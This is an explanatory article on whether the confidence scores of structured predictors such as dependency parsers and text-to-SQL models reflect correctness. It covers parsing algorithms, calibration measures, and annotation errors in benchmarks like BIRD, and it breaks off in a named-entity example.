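# Does a structured predictor's confidence score show that its output is correct?

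## How a structured predictor builds and scores an output

A structured predictor is a learned system whose output consists of many interdependent parts. Parsers turn a sentence into a tree of grammatical relations, translation systems turn it into a sentence in another language, and other systems write database queries or predict how a protein folds. Most of them assign numerical scores to candidate outputs, or to the small steps that build an output, and return a candidate that scores well. People who have to act on the output would like to treat its score as evidence that it is correct.

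In *How to compute tag SCORE in pos.teach?*, a thread on the support forum for the annotation tool Prodigy, a user named Jeff put a version of that question to Matthew Honnibal, who wrote the language-processing library spaCy. Honnibal needed only a few lines of code to get probabilities from spaCy's tagger, which labels words as nouns, verbs and so on. When Jeff asked for the same from the parser, Honnibal replied that this was "much harder" because of the parser's training objective. The documentation page for spaCy's *DependencyParser* lists the parser's outputs as each word's place in the tree, the type of relation, and the sentence boundaries, with no probabilities. The parser does compute scores at every step, because it needs them to make each choice.

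### Outputs with many parts

In structured prediction, unlike ordinary classification, the parts of an output depend on one another and the number of possible outputs grows exponentially with the size of the input, according to *Learning to Predict Combinatorial Structures* (2009). A spam filter can score both of its labels, but a tagger that chooses among ten word classes for each of 20 words has $10^{20}$ possible label sequences. *Learning Energy-Based Approximate Inference Networks for Structured Applications in NLP* (2021) points out that for translation, the set of possible outputs is infinite. No program can score that many candidates one by one, so it has to score pieces of an output and search for a good combination.

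In a dependency tree the pieces are arcs between words. Every word has exactly one head, the word on which it depends, and the main verb hangs from an artificial node, the root. Take "They ate the pizza with anchovies", a favourite example in Explosion's *Parsing English in 500 Lines of Python* (2013), a tutorial from the company behind spaCy. *They* and *pizza* depend on *ate*, as its subject and object, and *the* depends on *pizza*. That leaves *with anchovies*. If *with* depends on *pizza*, the anchovies are a topping; if it depends on *ate*, they are cutlery, or perhaps company. The two trees differ in a single arc, and readers settle the matter from knowledge of the world, usually without noticing that there was anything to settle. (Some annotation schemes make *anchovies* rather than *with* the head of the phrase. The ambiguity is the same.)

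Six words allow many more trees than these two. According to *Memory limitations are hidden in grammar* (2019), $n$ words can form $n^{n-2}$ different trees if the direction of the arcs is ignored. Any of the $n$ words can then be the top, which makes $n^{n-1}$ trees. That is 7,776 trees for six words and about $5 \times 10^{24}$ for twenty. Many parsers therefore rule out trees whose arcs cross when drawn above the sentence, a restriction known as projectivity. Dependencies seldom cross in practice, as *Formal Constraints on Dependency Syntax* (2026) notes, and the restriction leaves the parser fewer trees to search. It cuts the count for six words to 728, but seven words still allow 3,876. Most of these trees are nonsense, but Petrov (2016), in *Announcing SyntaxNet*, Google's release of its parser, put the number of possible structures for a sentence of 20 or 30 words at up to tens of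 thousands.

### A parser at work, action by action

A transition-based parser builds one tree through a sequence of small actions, without examining every possible tree. A classifier scores the available actions at each step. *Algorithms for Deterministic Incremental Dependency Parsing* (Nivre, 2008) gives a general formal description of such parsers. A configuration is the state of the parse at one point. It consists of a stack of partly processed words, a buffer of words still to come, and the arcs built so far. A transition system consists of the configurations, the actions that lead from one to the next, a starting configuration for each sentence, and a set of final configurations.

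Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, describe a common system, arc-standard, with three actions:

- SHIFT moves the next word from the buffer to the top of the stack.
- LEFTARC makes the top word of the stack the head of the word beneath it, and removes the lower word.
- RIGHTARC makes the lower of the two words the head of the top word, and removes the top word.

SHIFT needs a word in the buffer, and the other two actions need two items on the stack. LEFTARC is also illegal when the lower item is the root, which can have no head. The table shows a parser of this kind processing the anchovies sentence. The scores are made up, the top of the stack is on the right, and bold marks the winning action.

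| Step | Stack | Buffer | Legal actions and their scores | New arc (head → dependent) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | root | They ate the pizza with anchovies | **SHIFT 3.1** | |
| 2 | root, They | ate the pizza with anchovies | **SHIFT 4.0**, RIGHTARC −1.0 | |
| 3 | root, They, ate | the pizza with anchovies | **LEFTARC 5.0**, SHIFT 1.0, RIGHTARC 0.0 | ate → They |
| 4 | root, ate | the pizza with anchovies | **SHIFT 3.5**, RIGHTARC −0.5 | |
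| 5 | root, ate, the | pizza with anchovies | **SHIFT 4.5**, RIGHTARC 0.5, LEFTARC −1.0 | |
| 6 | root, ate, the, pizza | with anchovies | **LEFTARC 6.0**, SHIFT 1.0, RIGHTARC 0.0 | pizza → the |
| 7 | root, ate, pizza | with anchovies | **SHIFT 2.0**, RIGHTARC 1.6, LEFTARC −3.0 | |
| 8 | root, ate, pizza, with | anchovies | **SHIFT 3.0**, RIGHTARC −1.0, LEFTARC −2.0 | |
| 9 | root, ate, pizza, with, anchovies | (empty) | **RIGHTARC 5.5**, LEFTARC 0.5 | with → anchovies |
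| 10 | root, ate, pizza, with | (empty) | **RIGHTARC 4.0**, LEFTARC −1.0 | pizza → with |
| 11 | root, ate, pizza | (empty) | **RIGHTARC 4.5**, LEFTARC −1.5 | ate → pizza |
| 12 | root, ate | (empty) | **RIGHTARC 2.2** | root → ate |

After step 12, only the root remains and the tree is complete. A sentence of $m$ words always takes $2m$ actions in this system, because each word enters and leaves the stack once.

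The parser commits to an attachment for the ambiguous phrase *with anchovies* at step 7, while both words are still in the buffer. RIGHTARC would attach *pizza* to *ate* and remove *pizza* from the stack, after which no further word, including *with*, could depend on it. SHIFT keeps *pizza* available.

The scores themselves come from a learned function of the configuration. In the older design, a program turns the configuration into a long list of features ("the top word is *pizza* and the next word is *with*"), and every feature carries a learned weight for each action. Goldberg (2013), in *Dynamic-oracle Transition-based Parsing with Calibrated Probabilistic Output*, writes the score of action $y$ in configuration $x$ as

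$$\text{score}(x, y; w) = w \cdot \phi(x, y),$$

where $\phi$ is the list of features and $w$ the list of weights, so the score is simply a sum of the weights that apply. Neural parsers compute the features instead of taking them from a programmer. A typical one, in Jurafsky and Martin's description, first runs the whole sentence through an encoder network, then feeds the resulting vectors for the top two stack words and the next buffer word to a second network that scores the actions. With an encoder of that kind, *anchovies* can influence the choice at step 7 before the parser has reached it.

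### Greedy search and beam search

The parser in the table used greedy search, taking the best-scoring legal action at each step and discarding the others. This is fast, but the parser cannot undo an action. Suppose the sentence had been "They ate the pizza with forks" and the classifier looked no further ahead than the next word. Its input at step 7 would be the same, so SHIFT would still win by 2.0 to 1.6, and the parser would wrongly attach "with forks" to "pizza" instead of "ate".

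Beam search keeps several partial parses at once. At each step it applies every legal action to every parse in the beam, scores each result by adding the new action's score to its predecessor's score, and keeps the best few. A beam of width two would keep both options past step 7. Once the parser reached *forks*, a low score for the arc from *pizza* to *with* could move the first parse below the second.

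Researchers measure the gain from beam search by comparing a parser's trees with a gold standard, the trees that human annotators drew or corrected for the same sentences. Collections of such trees, called treebanks, also supply the examples from which a parser learns its weights. In *Globally Normalized Transition-Based Neural Networks*, Andor, Alberti and colleagues (2016) tested one model with both greedy and beam search on *Wall Street Journal* text. Greedy search found the right head for 92.95% of words, and a beam of 32 raised that to 93.59%. The gain is small, and Keith, Blodgett and O'Connor (2018) point out in *Monte Carlo Syntax Marginals for Exploring and Using Dependency Parses* that neither method is guaranteed to find the tree that the model itself rates most probable.

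### Scoring whole trees

Graph-based parsers go about it differently. They score every possible arc between two words in advance and look for the tree whose arcs have the highest total:

$$\text{Score}(t) = \sum_{e \in t} \text{Score}(e).$$

Jurafsky and Martin parse the sentence "Book that flight". The best arc into *Book* comes from the root and scores 12, the best arc into *that* comes from *flight* and scores 7, and the best arc into *flight* comes from *that* and scores 8. These scores total 27, but the arcs do not form a tree, because *that* and *flight* would each be the head of the other. A standard algorithm, which Chu and Liu and also Edmonds discovered in the 1960s, breaks such loops and finds the highest-scoring tree. Here it keeps the arc from *flight* to *that* and makes *flight* depend on *Book*, which scores 7 and brings the total to 26. The second-best tree, in which *that*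 depends on *Book* and *flight* depends on *that*, scores 25.

When a tree's score is the sum of its arc scores, this search is exact, so the parser returns its highest-scoring tree. The search also handles crossing arcs, as in "JetBlue canceled our flight this morning which was already late", where "which was already late" describes the flight, not the morning.

### Three kinds of number

A user who asks such a system for "the score" may get any of three quite different quantities.

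The scoring function outputs a linear score, a sum of weights that can be any real number. Goldberg notes that when a parser learns its weights with the perceptron, a simple error-correcting method, the only guarantee is that the highest-scoring action counts as the best one. The size of its score, and the gap between it and the other scores, need not mean anything. The totals in a graph-based parser are also partly arbitrary. Subtracting 4 from the score of every arc that enters *flight* lowers the total of every possible tree by exactly 4, so the same tree wins with 22 instead of 26.

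A step probability comes from putting the scores of the legal actions through the softmax function, which makes them positive and divides by their sum. For action $a$ in configuration $s$, with linear scores $\rho$,

$$p(a \mid s) = \frac{\exp \rho(s, a)}{\sum_{a' \text{ legal in } s} \exp \rho(s, a')}.$$

Softmax converts the scores at step 7 from 2.0, 1.6 and −3.0 to 0.596, 0.400 and 0.004. Adding 100 to all three scores would leave these results unchanged, because they depend only on the differences between scores. An action's probability therefore depends on which other actions are legal. SHIFT gets 0.596 for a score of 2.0 at step 7, while the only legal action at step 12 gets 1 for a score of 2.2. These numbers have the form of probabilities, but that doesn't establish their calibration, which is how well they match how often the parser is right. Graph-based parsers can apply the same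 function to the scores of each word's possible heads.

A whole-output probability covers the complete sequence of actions. Andor and colleagues write it as the product of the step probabilities, each conditional on everything that came before:

$$p(a_1, \dots, a_n \mid x) = \prod_{j=1}^{n} p(a_j \mid a_1, \dots, a_{j-1}, x).$$

Products of many small numbers are awkward to compute, so programs add logarithms instead:

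$$\ln p(a_1, \dots, a_n \mid x) = \sum_{j=1}^{n} \ln p(a_j \mid a_1, \dots, a_{j-1}, x).$$

When a parser of this kind uses beam search, it adds up these logarithms instead of the raw scores. For the twelve actions in the table, the linear scores sum to 47.3 and the log-probabilities sum to −0.64, which gives the whole sequence a probability of 0.53. Step 7 accounts for about four fifths of the −0.64.

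Strictly, 0.53 belongs to the sequence of actions and not to the tree. The parser could have put off attaching *They* until it had dealt with the pizza and arrived at an identical tree by another route, and the tree's own probability is the sum over all such routes. Graph-based models avoid this complication because they can assign probabilities to trees directly. *Efficient Sampling of Dependency Structures* (2021) gives each tree a weight, the product of the weights of its arcs, and divides by the total weight of all trees. If the weight of an arc is the exponential of its score, then

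$$p(t \mid x) = \frac{\exp \text{Score}(t)}{\sum_{t'} \exp \text{Score}(t')}.$$

"Book that flight" has nine possible trees. The three best have total scores of 26, 25 and 24, which give them probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The other six have a combined probability of almost zero.

### The same construction, token by token

Most of this also applies outside parsing. *Unsupervised Search-based Structured Prediction* (2009) describes a general method of breaking the output into a sequence of smaller predictions, each of which may depend on the earlier ones. A language model that writes a translation, a database query or an answer to a question uses exactly this method. Its configuration is the input plus the text so far, and its actions are the tokens (words or pieces of words) that could come next. A network gives every token in the vocabulary a linear score, and softmax turns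 the scores into step probabilities. The probability of the whole text is the product of the step probabilities of the chosen tokens.

Suppose a model is turning a customer's request into a query and has written `SELECT name FROM pizzas WHERE`. It now scores `topping`, `price` and many thousands of other tokens, much as the parser scored SHIFT and RIGHTARC. Greedy search adds the highest-scoring token to the query, while beam search keeps several partial queries at each step. Some systems also block any token that would break the query language's grammar, much as the parser was limited to a list of legal actions.

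Every arc-standard parse of a six-word sentence takes twelve actions, so the probabilities of alternative parses are all products of the same number of factors. But alternative translations of a sentence can differ in length, because a language model generates tokens until it produces a special end token. If every token has probability 0.95, a ten-token translation has a whole-output probability of 0.60 and a thirty-token one has 0.21.

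## What counts as correct, and two ways a score can track it

To check a confidence of 0.9, we first have to decide which event it refers to. There is little choice with a spam filter, because its single label is either right or wrong. Kuleshov and Liang (2015) point out in *Calibrated Structured Prediction* that users of a structured predictor may want many different probabilities about the same output. In their example, a system reads a handwritten word as "land". One user wants the probability that the whole word is right, while another wants only the probability that the first letter is right.

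Kuleshov and Liang illustrate this with a confidence of 0.8 for the whole word and 0.8, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.8 for its four letters. If the letters went wrong independently, the word would be right only 52% of the time (0.8 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.8). For all five numbers to hold, the two letters with 0.8 confidence, *l* and *d*, must always be right or wrong together.

The gap widens with the size of the output. Take a tree with 20 arcs, each of which has a 95% chance of being right. If errors are independent, the chance of a fully correct tree is

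$$0.95^{20} \approx 0.36.$$

Parsing errors are rarely independent, since one bad attachment often forces another. With 20 arcs per tree and 95% accuracy per arc, 95% of trees would be perfect if the arcs in each tree were always all right or all wrong, but none would be if every tree had exactly one wrong arc. So one can infer very little about accuracy per tree from accuracy per arc without also knowing how the errors cluster.

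Many users need more than one correct arc but less than a perfect tree. A program that extracts who ate what from the anchovies sentence needs two arcs, from *ate* to *They* and from *ate* to *pizza*, and if arc errors are independent, it gets both right about 90% of the time. Someone who accepts up to two wrong arcs out of 20 will be satisfied with 92% of trees. For translations, where "fully correct" is hard to define, the event might be that a human judge rates the text above some threshold, and the meaning of the confidence then depends on that threshold.

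When a model builds its output step by step, a test of correctness also depends on whether each step follows the correct earlier steps or the model's own. Stengel-Eskin and Van Durme (2022), in *Calibrated Interpretation*, tested models that turn requests into programs. To check confidence in single tokens, they gave the model the correct program up to each point and checked whether its next token was right. This measures the chance that a token is correct when all the earlier ones are. In use, the model continues from its own earlier tokens, including any mistakes, so for whole programs they graded the programs it wrote.

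### Conventions, ambiguity and equivalent outputs

Even a narrow claim such as "this arc is right" depends on a set of rules. Explosion's parsing tutorial describes correctness as "defined by convention", meaning by the guidelines that annotators follow. Its example is an instruction to a phone: "Set volume to zero when I'm in a meeting, unless John's school calls." The tutorial's parser gave "John's school calls" the structure that the guidelines prescribe for "John's school clothes", with *calls* as a noun. That counts as a mistake, although the guidelines could in theory have swapped the two structures. They do need to give the two phrases different structures, because a program that acts on the instruction needs a parse that shows the school is doing the calling.

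Other conventions are close to arbitrary. *Linguistically debatable or just plain wrong?* (Plank, Hovy and Søgaard, 2014) notes that some schemes make an auxiliary verb the head of the main verb, while others do the reverse. A parser that has learned one scheme can therefore be confident and consistent but still be wrong under the other. *THIVLVC* (Pommeret, Wagret and Deret, 2026) reports a small case of this with a Latin parser that uses a language model to revise a conventional parser's trees. The parser's examples came from a treebank that labels *unde* ("whence") as an adverb of place, but the test set labels it as a plain adverb, so the parser lost marks for a label that its developers consider equally defensible.

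Some sentences have two legitimate readings under a single scheme. In Seneca's *hic rapax torrens cadit*, the word *hic* can mean "this" and modify *torrens* ("torrent"), or mean "here" and modify *cadit* ("falls"). Pommeret and colleagues find both readings sound, but a treebank stores only one. English has many similar cases with word classes. For example, *social* in "social media" can be labeled an adjective or part of a compound noun. Plank and colleagues asked three annotators with doctorates in linguistics to judge 440 pairs of conflicting labels, and only about 20% of the conflicts involved a real error. They also showed ten hard examples to nine linguistics professors and lecturers, who disagreed about eight.

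If 70% of competent annotators would choose a parser's reading, its confidence should be 1 if "correct" means agreeing with the majority, but 0.7 if it means agreeing with an annotator picked at random. Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2022), in *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree*, argued that the majority is the wrong target for tasks where people inherently disagree. Tao, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth*, measured the harm in a simulation with an ordinary three-class classifier, where annotators split 70 to 30 on one group of inputs. Adjusting the classifier's confidence to fit majority labels cut the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 3.25% to 1.11% when accuracy was measured against those labels, but increased it from 6.26% to 9.64% when accuracy was measured against labels drawn from individual annotators.

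Different outputs can also be equally correct. The conditions `x > 0 AND x < 5` and `x < 5 AND x > 0` are logically equivalent, but a program that checks for an exact match with the gold standard will reject one of them. Stengel-Eskin and Van Durme give this example, and they chose to study programs partly because correctness is even harder to measure for translations. A sentence has so many acceptable translations that automatic quality metrics measure correctness only noisily, and nobody can check confidence more precisely than they can check accuracy.

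For database queries, one can instead run the system's query and the human-written gold query and compare the results. But if the gold query happens to return nothing, every other query that returns nothing will pass. *Taming SQL Complexity* (2025) describes the opposite problem too, in which a good query fails because of a column order that the user never cared about. *Fundamental Challenges in Evaluating Text2SQL Solutions and Detecting Their Limitations* (2025) uses a strict definition of equivalence, under which two queries must give the same result on every valid database with the same structure. No algorithm can decide that for all pairs of queries.

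*SpotIt* (Klopfenstein, He and colleagues, 2025) came closer by using a program to search for a small database on which the two queries differ. Ten systems were tested on BIRD, a widely used collection of questions about databases, each with a gold query. Their measured accuracy fell by 11.3% to 14.2% compared with the official check, which uses one fixed database per question. Some of the lost marks were undeserved, as with a question that asked how many male patients with a certain diagnosis "did not stay in the hospital". The gold query counted examinations and the system's query counted patients. Both returned 2 on the official database, and Klopfenstein and colleagues judged that either could be right, depending on whether the user was asking about workload or about people.

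The marking rule also affects how overconfident a model appears. Stengel-Eskin and Van Durme found that the model T5-base was overconfident about its queries under every rule they tried. It was less so when they compared the queries' results than when they required an exact match, even though its confidences were the same in both cases.

### Errors in the gold standard

Sometimes the gold standard is wrong. Another BIRD question asks for the birth date of the youngest patient with an abnormal level of a certain protein. The gold query is meant to exclude two normal values, written `-` and `+-`, with the condition `rnp != '-' OR '+-'`. The database treats `'+-'` on its own as false, so the query excludes only the first value. All ten systems that Klopfenstein and colleagues tested wrote queries that were not equivalent to this one.

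Such errors are common. In *SALUS*, Zhou, Colaco and colleagues (2026) drew 200 BIRD questions at random. Two doctoral students reviewed each one, with two professors settling disagreements, and they found 68 faulty items (34%). The BIRD team's November 2025 revision had left 47 of the 68 unchanged. Zhou and colleagues then ran an automatic error detector on the full set and, after correcting for its known rate of mistakes, estimated that 37% of the revised BIRD development set is faulty (95% interval 30% to 43%), along with 27% of Spider, an older collection.

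Other audits have put the figure between 7% and over 50%, largely because they differ in what they count as an error and how thoroughly they check. *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (Jin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports 52.8% for a 498-question selection from BIRD and 62.8% for the 121 questions with public answers in Spider 2.0-Snow, a harder successor to Spider. These figures include ambiguous questions, which account for 78 of the 263 faulty BIRD items. Many of the rest are clearer errors. For example, one question asks about pupils in grades 1 to 12, but its gold query uses a column that also counts kindergarten.

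Jin and colleagues also measured how these errors affect marks. They took 100 BIRD questions, found that 48 needed correcting, and ran 16 systems on the original and corrected versions. On average, 16.4 of a system's answers went from wrong to right and 8.0 went from right to wrong, so about a quarter of the marks changed. CHESS gained the most, rising from 62% to 81%. If it had attached a confidence of 0.8 to every query, it would have looked overconfident by 18 points on the original questions and almost perfectly calibrated on the corrected ones.

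Treebanks have the same problem, though its extent is harder to measure. Pommeret and colleagues took 300 places where their Latin parser differed from the gold standard and showed both versions to two annotators, without saying which was which. The annotators agreed with each other on 167 of these, preferring the parser in 89 and the gold standard in 78. Many of the parser's apparent errors were therefore not errors, though the split is too close to even to show that the parser is better. In one sentence, the gold standard labels the preposition *ex* as if it introduced a clause, but in another it labels it correctly.

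A gold standard can also be biased towards a particular parser, because annotators often save time by correcting a parser's output and tend to leave its choices in place. Berzak, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations*, built several gold standards for the same 360 sentences written by learners of English. The Turbo parser found the right head for 87.29% of words when scored against a gold standard that began with human annotation, and for 91.86% when scored against one that began with Turbo's own output. A constant confidence of 0.90 would be too high by the first gold standard and too low by the second. On newspaper text, Berzak and colleagues found that human annotators agreed with each other on 94.17% of dependencies, about as well as the best parsers of the time agreed with the gold standard, so part of the parsers' apparent error was probably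 disagreement about the right answer.

### Calibration and discrimination

Suppose that the user has settled on an event and a marking rule. Let $y$ be 1 if the event holds and 0 if it doesn't, and let $F(x)$ be the confidence that the system reports for input $x$. The system is perfectly calibrated if, for every value $p$ that it reports,

$$P(y = 1 \mid F(x) = p) = p.$$

Of all the outputs with a confidence of 0.8, 80% are then correct. Discrimination is a matter of order. If $s$ is the score of a randomly chosen correct output and $s'$ that of a randomly chosen incorrect one, a usual measure of discrimination is

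$$\text{AUROC} = P(s > s') + \tfrac{1}{2}P(s = s').$$

The name stands for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve", because the area under that curve, a plot from signal detection, is the same number. A value of 1 means every correct output scores higher than every incorrect one, and 0.5 is no better than chance. The scores need not be probabilities, so the measure applies equally well to a parser's linear scores.

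Neither property implies the other. If 36% of a parser's trees are fully correct, a program that assigns 0.36 to every tree is perfectly calibrated, but its scores are useless for deciding which trees to trust, and its AUROC is 0.5. Conversely, a parser that gave 0.99 to every correct tree and 0.98 to every incorrect one would rank them perfectly but be badly calibrated.

Kuleshov and Liang use a formula from the forecasting literature to show how the two properties combine. Let $T(x) = P(y = 1 \mid F(x))$ be the true frequency of correct outputs among those that receive the same confidence as $x$. The error $y - F$ is the sum of $y - T$ and $T - F$. Among outputs with the same confidence, $y - T$ averages zero, so the cross term vanishes when one squares the sum and takes the average. For the same reason, the average of $(y - T)^2$ is the variance of $y$ minus the variance of $T$. The result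 is

$$E[(y - F)^2] = \underbrace{\text{Var}[y]}_{\text{uncertainty}} - \underbrace{\text{Var}[T]}_{\text{sharpness}} + \underbrace{E[(T - F)^2]}_{\text{calibration error}}.$$

Uncertainty depends only on how often the event happens, so the forecaster can't change it. Sharpness is how much the true frequency varies between outputs with different confidences. It depends on how the forecaster groups the outputs. The confidence assigned to each group affects only calibration error.

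Their example has three equally common inputs. The event never happens for input 0, always happens for input 1 and happens half the time for input 2, so the uncertainty is 0.25. The table lists their four forecasters, with the squared loss calculated from the formula.

| Forecaster | Input 0 | Input 1 | Input 2 | Calibration error | Sharpness | Squared loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True probabilities | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.167 | 0.083 |
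| Always the base rate | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.250 |
| Sharp but uncalibrated | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.030 | 0.167 | 0.113 |
| Calibrated, less sharp | 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.125 | 0.125 |

The uncalibrated forecaster in the third row has a lower loss than the calibrated one below it. It gives each of the three inputs a different confidence, which lowers its loss more than its inaccurate numbers raise it. Changing 0.2, 0.8 and 0.4 to 0, 1 and 0.5 would fully correct those numbers. The forecaster in the last row gives inputs 1 and 2 the same confidence, so someone who sees only the confidence cannot distinguish them.

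A structured predictor usually reports many confidences per output, and researchers check them all together, which can hide miscalibration at individual positions. Kuleshov and Liang imagine an output with two positions, where the event at the first happens half the time and the event at the second always happens. A system that reports 0.75 for both is perfectly calibrated over the pool, since three quarters of the events happen. But a user who looks only at the first position will see the event happen half the time, despite the reported confidence of 0.75.

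A parser's confidence scores can be calibrated overall but misleading for particular kinds of arc. Attaching *the* to the noun after it is easy, while attaching *with* is hard, and articles are common. If a parser attached articles correctly 99% of the time and prepositions 80% of the time, with three articles for every preposition, a confidence of 0.94 for all of them would be calibrated to within half a percentage point. That score would mislead anyone who wanted to know whether a preposition was attached correctly. Checking calibration separately for the kinds of arc that matter avoids this problem, but it requires more marked examples.

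### Measuring both on a finite sample

The definition of calibration refers to all outputs with confidence exactly $p$, and a test set may contain only one of those. Researchers therefore sort outputs into bins by confidence and compare averages. With $n$ outputs in bins $B_1, \dots, B_m$, the expected calibration error is

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{i=1}^{m} \frac{|B_i|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_i) - \text{conf}(B_i)\bigr|,$$

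where acc is the share of correct outputs in the bin and conf is their average confidence.

The traditional bins have equal width, such as 0 to 0.1 and 0.1 to 0.2. Nguyen and O'Connor (2015), in *Posterior calibration and exploratory analysis for natural language processing models*, pointed out that equal-width bins suit language models poorly, because most of the models' confidences are near 0 or 1. The middle bins then hold so few examples that their measured accuracy is mostly noise. In the fuller bins, errors can cancel. Suppose a parser gives half of its arcs a confidence of 0.91 and the other half 0.99. The arcs at 0.91 are right 99% of the time, and those at 0.99 only 91%. All of them fall into the top bin, where average confidence and accuracy are both 0.95. The measured error is therefore zero, although every confidence is off by eight points and the ranking is backwards.

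Nguyen and O'Connor instead put an equal number of examples in each bin, so bins are narrower where confidences are close together. The standard error of a bin's accuracy is then at most $0.5/\sqrt{\beta}$ for $\beta$ examples, or about 0.035 for 200 examples and 0.007 for 5,000. They had no principled way to choose $\beta$. Large bins average out real errors and make a model look better than it is, while small bins add noise that makes it look worse. A calibration error is therefore hard to interpret without the bin size.

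A small calibration error per arc can become a large one for the whole tree. If a parser gives every arc a confidence of 0.99 and 97% of the arcs are correct, its calibration error per arc is only 0.02. But if arc errors are independent, a user who multiplies the confidences for a 20-arc tree will expect it to be fully correct 82% of the time, when it will be fully correct only 54% of the time.

Squared loss, called the Brier score for yes-or-no events, needs no bins. By the formula above, it rewards both calibration and sharpness. This makes it a good overall measure, but a bad value could come from poor calibration or poor sharpness, and the score alone can't distinguish them. For users who can reject outputs, a risk-coverage curve is the most direct measure. It shows the error rate among accepted outputs (the risk) when the user accepts only the best-scoring 10%, 20% and so on (the coverage).

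A made-up example shows how the measures differ. A parser produces 100 trees. It gives 40 trees a confidence of 0.99, and 36 of them are correct. It gives another 40 a confidence of 0.95, and 24 are correct. It gives the remaining 20 a confidence of 0.90, and 4 are correct. The table compares these raw confidences with two replacements. One replaces each confidence with the fraction of trees at that confidence that were correct (0.9, 0.6 and 0.2), and the other gives every tree the base rate of 0.64.

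| Measure | Raw confidence | Observed frequencies | Base rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECE (lower is better) | 0.316 | 0 | 0 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.314 | 0.164 | 0.230 |
| AUROC (higher is better) | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Error rate at 40% coverage | 10% | 10% | 36% |
| Error rate at 80% coverage | 25% | 25% | 36% |
| Error rate at 100% coverage | 36% | 36% | 36% |

By the Brier score, the raw confidences are worse than no information at all. Yet a user who ignored their values and accepted only the top 40 trees would cut the error rate from 36% to 10%, which the base rate can't help anyone to do. (The zeros in the ECE row are flattering, because the replacement values come from the same 100 trees that the table uses to test them. On new trees, both errors would probably be above zero.)

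### What rescaling can repair

The first two columns have the same AUROC and error rates because the replacement kept the trees in the same order. Applying any strictly increasing function $g$ to the scores also keeps the order, so it leaves the AUROC and error rates unchanged. Let $c(s) = P(y = 1 \mid s)$ be the true chance that an output with score $s$ is correct.

- For any two outputs $a$ and $b$, $g(s_a) > g(s_b)$ exactly when $s_a > s_b$, so the ranking, the AUROC and the risk-coverage curve stay the same.
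- If $c$ is strictly increasing, choosing $g = c$ gives $P(y = 1 \mid g(s) = p) = p$, which is perfect calibration.

The condition on $c$ matters because if outputs with a score of 0.9 are right less often than those with 0.8, no strictly increasing map can be perfectly calibrated. It would have to map 0.9 to a lower value than 0.8. Stengel-Eskin and Van Durme found that the token accuracy of the model BART-large dropped in one band of high confidence, which was full of parentheses and other routine symbols. A map that merges the affected scores into one value can restore calibration there, but it loses some sharpness, as with the forecaster that gave 0.75 to two different inputs.

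To rank outputs better, a system needs information the score doesn't contain. For the handwritten words, Kuleshov and Liang gave their recalibration method a few such facts, including whether the word the system read was in the dictionary.

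## What the step scores of a transition-based parser mean

A transition-based parser learns its scores in training, so what they mean depends on what the training rewarded. Most of these parsers are trained to give an acceptable action the highest score. A parser can do that well even if its scores don't show how likely an action is to be correct, let alone the finished tree.

### Scores that only rank

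The perceptron starts with every weight at zero and goes through the treebank one configuration at a time. If the highest-scoring action $\hat{y}$ in configuration $x$ is the correct action $y$, it changes nothing. Otherwise it makes the update

$$w \leftarrow w + \phi(x, y) - \phi(x, \hat{y}),$$

which raises the score of the correct action and lowers the score of the wrong one. Whether SHIFT leads by 0.01 or by 10, the perceptron leaves the weights alone as long as SHIFT is correct.

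Even the scale of a perceptron's scores is arbitrary, and Goldberg warns against reading anything into it. If every update were ten times as large, every weight would be too, and the parser would still build the same trees. At step 7 of the anchovies sentence, the scores would be 20, 16 and −30 instead of 2.0, 1.6 and −3.0, and softmax would give SHIFT a probability of 0.98 instead of 0.60. With weights a tenth of their original size, the probability would be 0.39.

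Margin-based training, the method behind support vector machines, requires the correct action to outscore the others by a fixed amount, often 1. Once it does, the example stops affecting the weights. A lead of 1 is therefore roughly the point where training stopped trying to widen the gap, and it doesn't correspond to any particular error rate.

### The right action in the wrong tree

A treebank contains trees, not actions, so training also needs a program called an oracle to determine which actions are correct. The older kind, a static oracle, turns each gold tree into a single sequence of actions. Goldberg and Nivre (2013), in *Training Deterministic Parsers with Non-Deterministic Oracles*, point out that such an oracle is valid only until the parser makes a mistake. After that, the parser is in a configuration that never occurred in training, and it is more likely to make another mistake.

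A dynamic oracle can evaluate actions in any configuration, including those that follow a mistake. An action's cost is the number of gold arcs that the parser could still have built before the action but can't build after it. Every action with a cost of zero counts as correct, and there is always at least one. During training, the parser sometimes follows its own wrong choices, and the oracle then identifies the actions that lose no more gold arcs.

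Goldberg's version is for the arc-eager system, in which an arc joins the top word of the stack to the next word in the buffer, and a separate action, REDUCE, removes a finished word from the stack. Suppose the parser has attached *pizza* to *ate*, with *pizza* on top of the stack and *with* next in the buffer, and the gold tree attaches *with* to *pizza*. REDUCE would remove *pizza* and lose that arc, so it has a cost of 1. If the parser chooses REDUCE anyway, *ate* is on top of the stack and the arc is already lost. Every legal action now has a cost of zero, including the one that attaches *with* to *ate*, so the oracle counts that action as correct even though it adds a wrong arc to the tree.

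In Goldberg's tests on English, this training raised the share of words that a perceptron parser attached to the right head from 91.06% to 92.28%. Ballesteros, Goldberg and colleagues (2016) applied the method to a neural parser in *Training with Exploration Improves a Greedy Stack LSTM Parser*. spaCy's documentation describes much the same procedure for its current parser. Training follows the actions that the current weights predict, and raises the scores of all actions compatible with the best parse still within reach.

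The effect on confidence is easiest to see in named entity recognition, the task of finding names, dates and similar expressions. spaCy's recognizer is also transition-based. For each word, it can begin an entity, continue one, close one, mark a single-word entity or leave the word outside any entity. For example, it might mistake *Grace* for a first name in the headline "Grace Period Ends Friday". The probabilities in this example are invented.

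| Word | Action taken | Probability | Actions that add no new error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grace | begin a person | 0.51 | leave outside |
| Period | close the person | 0.97 | close or continue |
| Ends | leave outside | 0.99 | leave outside |
| Friday | single-word date | 0.98 | single-word date |

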